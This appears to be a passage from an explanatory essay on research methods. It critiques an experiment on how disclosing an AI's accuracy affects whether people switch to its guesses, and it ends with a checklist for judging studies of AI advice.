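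The researchers count a switch only when the AI's guess differed from the participant's, but they divide by all decisions, so the published rates understate how often people switched when they disagreed with the AI. If people disagreed with the AI on two thirds of transcripts, as they would if both guessed at random among three contestants, they switched in 32%, 36% and 37% of disagreements without disclosure and in 20%, 26% and 34% with it. The 20% for Chen and colleagues' radiologists is based only on disagreements, so comparing it with the published 22% would wrongly suggest that the two groups were about equally likely to switch when the AI disagreed.

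This barely distorts the comparison between people with and without disclosure, because both groups judged the same transcripts, but it could distort comparisons between the AIs. If people disagreed with the 20% AI on 75% of its transcripts and with the 60% AI on 60%, the two undisclosed rates, which look similar in the table, would be 29% and 41% when recalculated as shares of disagreements.

The researchers published only the net change in accuracy, not how many switches corrected an error, introduced one or replaced one wrong guess with another. The totals still limit how many of each there could have been. With the undisclosed 60% AI, people made 24.9 switches per 100 decisions and gained 10.4 right answers, so they corrected between 10 and 18 errors and introduced at most 7. With the undisclosed 20% AI, they introduced between 5 and 13 errors and corrected at most 8.

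The 60% AI appears to have helped participants, but they left much of its help unused. The group that knew its accuracy scored 46%, though they could have scored 60% by taking its guess every time. Overconfidence probably explains much of this gap. On these transcripts, people were on average 60% confident in guesses that were right 37% of the time, so an AI with 60% accuracy would have seemed no better than they were. People who overestimate their own accuracy may therefore underuse an AI's advice even when they are told how accurate it is.

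### Which conclusions need paired answers

The fall from 30.1% to 25.5% with the undisclosed 20% AI was measured by comparing the same people's initial and final guesses. They could change a guess only by switching to the AI's, so those switches account for the whole fall.

The effect of disclosure on switching is the experiment's most secure result, because people were randomly assigned to learn the AI's accuracy or not, and both groups saw the same guesses on the same transcripts. With the 20% AI, people who knew its accuracy made about 8 fewer switches per 100 decisions than people who didn't. The reduction was 9 per 100 (p = 0.005) in a regression that allowed for repeated decisions by the same person and adjusted for confidence and perceived difficulty.

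The claim that disclosure protected people's *accuracy* is weaker. With the 20% AI, the two groups finished almost level, at 25.5% and 25.1%. Their accuracy changed by different amounts because the group that never learned the AI's accuracy had started 4.6 points higher, before anyone had heard of the AI. Chance could easily produce such a gap (p = 0.12). People who start with more right guesses also have more of them to lose by switching. Judging by the published totals, a regression that adjusted for whether each initial guess was right would put the benefit of disclosure between 2 and 4 points.

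Even the unadjusted difference in the changes, 4.2 points, is less certain than its p-value of 0.028 suggests, because the test treats each person's five decisions as independent. For switching, allowing for repeated decisions raised the standard error by over a fifth, and a similar increase here would raise the p-value to about 0.07. Among people with the 40% AI, average confidence in the initial guesses also differed between the groups, at 65.5% and 60.6% (p = 0.0035), although both had received the same treatment up to that point. Either this was an unlikely chance difference or the test gives p-values that are too small.

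Bhattacharya and colleagues contrast their design with that of *Corrupted by Algorithms* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether AI advice makes people dishonest. Its 1,817 participants were split into nine groups. Each person was asked to roll a die in private and report the result, and higher reports earned more money. Honest reports would average 3.5. The average was 3.98 without advice and 4.59 after people read an AI-written text encouraging them to lie. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that these results don't show whether a given participant would have lied without the advice.

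Using separate groups leaves a wide range of possible effects on reports of a six, which rose from 21% to 32%. The advice must have led at least 12 in every 100 people to report a six, and it could have led as many as 32 to do so if it also discouraged others from reporting one. Paired answers would narrow that range in most studies, but they would have worked badly in this one. Someone who reports a two, reads the advice and then reports a six for the same roll has admitted to lying. Since the roll is private, her first report might have been a lie too. Leib and colleagues gave up information about individuals so that they could study behaviour people prefer to hide.

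In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk and colleagues (2024) had 2,040 people each judge whether one written statement was true. In one of the four groups, people could request an algorithm's prediction, but those who did weren't shown it. Their answers show how people who want advice judge without it. Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment can't show this, because everyone saw the AI's guesses whether they wanted them or not.

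### Design choices and their alternatives

**Answer format.** Participants could submit only their own initial guess or the AI's. This makes switches easy to count, and both options took equal effort because the screen pre-selected neither. However, participants could not change to a third answer. With the 20% AI, initial guesses were right 28% of the time over both groups, so neither permitted answer was correct in at least 52% of decisions, and even someone who always chose the better answer could not have scored above 48%.

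The format also removes one benefit of disclosure. An AI that is right on one transcript in five does worse than chance, so its guess is evidence *against* the contestant it names. A participant who has no strong view and finds that she agrees with this AI should switch to one of the other two contestants, but the format didn't let her. A free second answer would have, but the researchers would then have had to analyse separately the answers that matched neither the participant's first choice nor the AI's, and more of the changes would have come from second thoughts.

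Bhattacharya and colleagues write that participants received 75 cents for each initial guess, right or wrong, and could earn a $3 bonus for a correct final guess. Participants still had a good reason to take the initial guesses seriously, because they were told in the instructions beforehand that they would earn the $3 for a correct guess on a randomly drawn transcript. They found out only later that the bonus would depend on their final choice.

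The drawback is that the rules change halfway through. Participants who notice may be less inclined to believe what they read next, including the AI's stated accuracy. Paying for either the initial or the final answer, chosen at random, would avoid this, but each answer would then count only half the time, so the researchers would have to double the bonus to keep the incentive as strong. They would also have to reveal at the start that a second answer was coming, or still explain the payment rule late.

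The researchers also paid for honest confidence ratings. A participant who reported a probability p that her guess was right earned about $1 minus (1 − p)² if it was right and $1 minus p² if it was wrong. This rule gives the highest average payment to people who report what they really believe. Participants reported 62% on average and were right about 35% of the time. Someone with that record who always reported 62% would earn about 70 cents on average. Leaving the slider at its starting point of 50% would earn her 75 cents whether she was right or wrong.

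The researchers set each AI's accuracy by drawing five transcripts, of which GPT-4 had judged one, two or three correctly, and showed the same five to everyone advised by that AI. The experiment uses 15 transcripts in total, and the 20% AI was right on one of its five. A single confusing transcript could therefore distort the result for that AI.

Comparisons between the AIs also reflect how hard each set was. Initial guesses were right 28% of the time on the 20% AI's set, 41% on the 40% AI's set and 37% on the 60% AI's set, even though participants rated the three sets as about equally hard.

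The researchers could have drawn a new set of five transcripts for each participant from the 74 that the AI got right and the 58 that it got wrong. This would have spread the results over many more cases, but added a little noise to the comparison between people with and without disclosure. It wouldn't have fully solved the problem, because the transcripts the AI got wrong may be harder for people too.

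Showing participants different models' guesses on the same transcript would avoid this problem. Hazra and Majumder also tried GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Bard on the game-show sessions. Where two models disagreed, some participants could have seen the right guess and others a wrong one. But sessions on which models disagree may not be typical, and the researchers would have to word any accuracy figure carefully because the advice would no longer come from a single system.

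The disclosure was unusually precise. Participants learned how many of *these five* guesses were right, whereas a real product's accuracy figure comes from other cases and may not apply to the user's own. Giving the AI's accuracy on all 132 transcripts would have been more realistic, but then everyone would have had to receive the same figure. Disclosure might well affect switching less with the vaguer information people usually get.

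The study had no control group that answered twice without seeing the AI's advice. Participants were often close to guessing, and they could reopen each transcript before their final choice, so some may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI. Suppose controls would abandon 15% of their initial guesses and divide them evenly between the other two contestants. Roughly 7 or 8 in every 100 disagreements would then end on the AI's guess without anyone having seen it. The advice would account for about 24 of the estimated 32 switches per 100 disagreements with the undisclosed 20% AI.

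A control group that saw no AI advice would have been difficult to add, because its members couldn't have chosen between their own guess and the AI's. Both groups would have needed to give a second answer that wasn't limited to that choice. With 90 controls for each set of transcripts, the guaranteed payments alone would have been about $1,150. The comparison between people with and without disclosure doesn't need this control group, since second thoughts should be about equally common among both.

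### When to ask what people expect of the AI

To explain the switch rates, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants how many of the AI's five guesses they thought were right. In the main experiment, the researchers asked this at the end because they suspected that stating an expectation first would lead people to adjust their choices to match it. Among people who didn't know the AI's accuracy, each extra guess they thought was right was associated with about 4 more switches per 100 decisions.

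That link doesn't show that high expectations cause switching. A participant who has just submitted three of the AI's guesses may say that the AI is good to justify her choices. Asking about expectations beforehand removes this possibility but may change the choices themselves. The researchers therefore recruited another 181 people, about 30 for each condition, and asked about their expectations just before showing them the AI's guesses. A correct estimate earned $1.50.

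| AI's accuracy | Told the accuracy? | Switches per 100 decisions, asked at end | Switches per 100 decisions, asked first | Change in accuracy, asked at end | Change in accuracy, asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 21.5 | 30.7 | −4.6 | −4.7 |
| 20% | Yes | 13.6 | 23.3 | −0.4 | −6.7 |
| 40% | No | 24.3 | 27.3 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| 40% | Yes | 17.1 | 18.7 | +2.2 | −2.7 |
| 60% | No | 24.9 | 24.5 | +10.4 | +9.7 |
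| 60% | Yes | 22.9 | 23.3 | +10.0 | +11.3 |

People switched to the 20% AI's answers significantly more often when they were first asked to estimate its accuracy, both without disclosure of its actual accuracy (p = 0.023) and with it (p = 0.005). The other four differences were small and not significant. People who had just estimated that the AI was right on three transcripts out of five may have found it hard to drop that estimate, even after reading that it was right on one.

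There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Without disclosure, people had the same information whichever AI they had, so a real effect of the question should have appeared with all three. The effect was clear only with the 20% AI, which suggests chance or something about those five transcripts. The researchers also changed the timing and the payment together, so the payment may have mattered more than the timing.

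The extra groups don't support the claim that disclosure protects accuracy either. When the question came first, people who knew they had the 20% AI lost 6.7 points, and people who didn't know lost 4.7. With only 30 people in each group, this difference can't refute the main result, but it is another reason to treat it as provisional.

The averages suggest that seeing the AI's guesses may have made people slightly less impressed with it. Among people who didn't know the AI's accuracy, those asked at the start expected it to get 3.16 guesses out of five right, and those asked at the end expected 2.80. The difference of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.14. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude instead that expectations were much the same whenever they asked, because a test comparing the two distributions found no significant difference.

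A researcher who mainly wants to measure switching should ask about expectations at the end, or ask a separate group that makes no choices. The separate group gives a clean average of expectations, but the researcher can't use it to link one person's expectation to her switching. If that link matters most, the researcher can randomise when people in the main sample are asked, with the same payment and enough people in each group to detect a change in switching.

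### A checklist for judging a study of AI advice

1. **What did participants know when they gave the initial answer?** Check whether they expected help and which answer they thought would earn money. The instructions are a better guide than the summary in the paper.
2. **What could they do after seeing the advice?** They may have had a free choice or only the options of keeping their answer and taking the AI's. Look for pre-filled answers and for anything that made changing harder than keeping.
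3. **What is the denominator of the switch rate?** If it includes cases where the person and the AI already agreed, don't compare it with a rate based on disagreement cases.
4. **How many errors did people correct, and how many did they introduce?** With three or more options, look for switches from one wrong answer to another as well.
5. **How often would answers have changed without advice?** A second-answer control group is the best evidence. Without one, be more cautious if people were guessing or judged each case afresh.
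6. **Did the groups differ only in what the researcher wanted to compare?** They should have had the same cases and the same advice, and chance should have decided who went where. If their initial accuracy differed, see whether the result survives adjusting for it.
7. **How many different cases were there, and on how many was the AI wrong?** Hundreds of participants can't make up for one or two wrong answers from the AI.
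8. **Do the standard errors allow for repeated answers?** They should cover both several answers from one person and many people's answers to one case.
9. **How would people have scored by always following the AI, or never?** These two figures show whether following it more often would have helped.
10. **What else did the researchers ask, and when?** Questions about confidence, difficulty or trust between the two answers can change the final one.
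11. **Where did the AI's accuracy come from?** Find out which model it was, how old it is, and whether the researchers selected cases to reach a chosen accuracy.
12. **Will real users answer before they see the advice?** If they won't, look for a group that saw the advice from the start.
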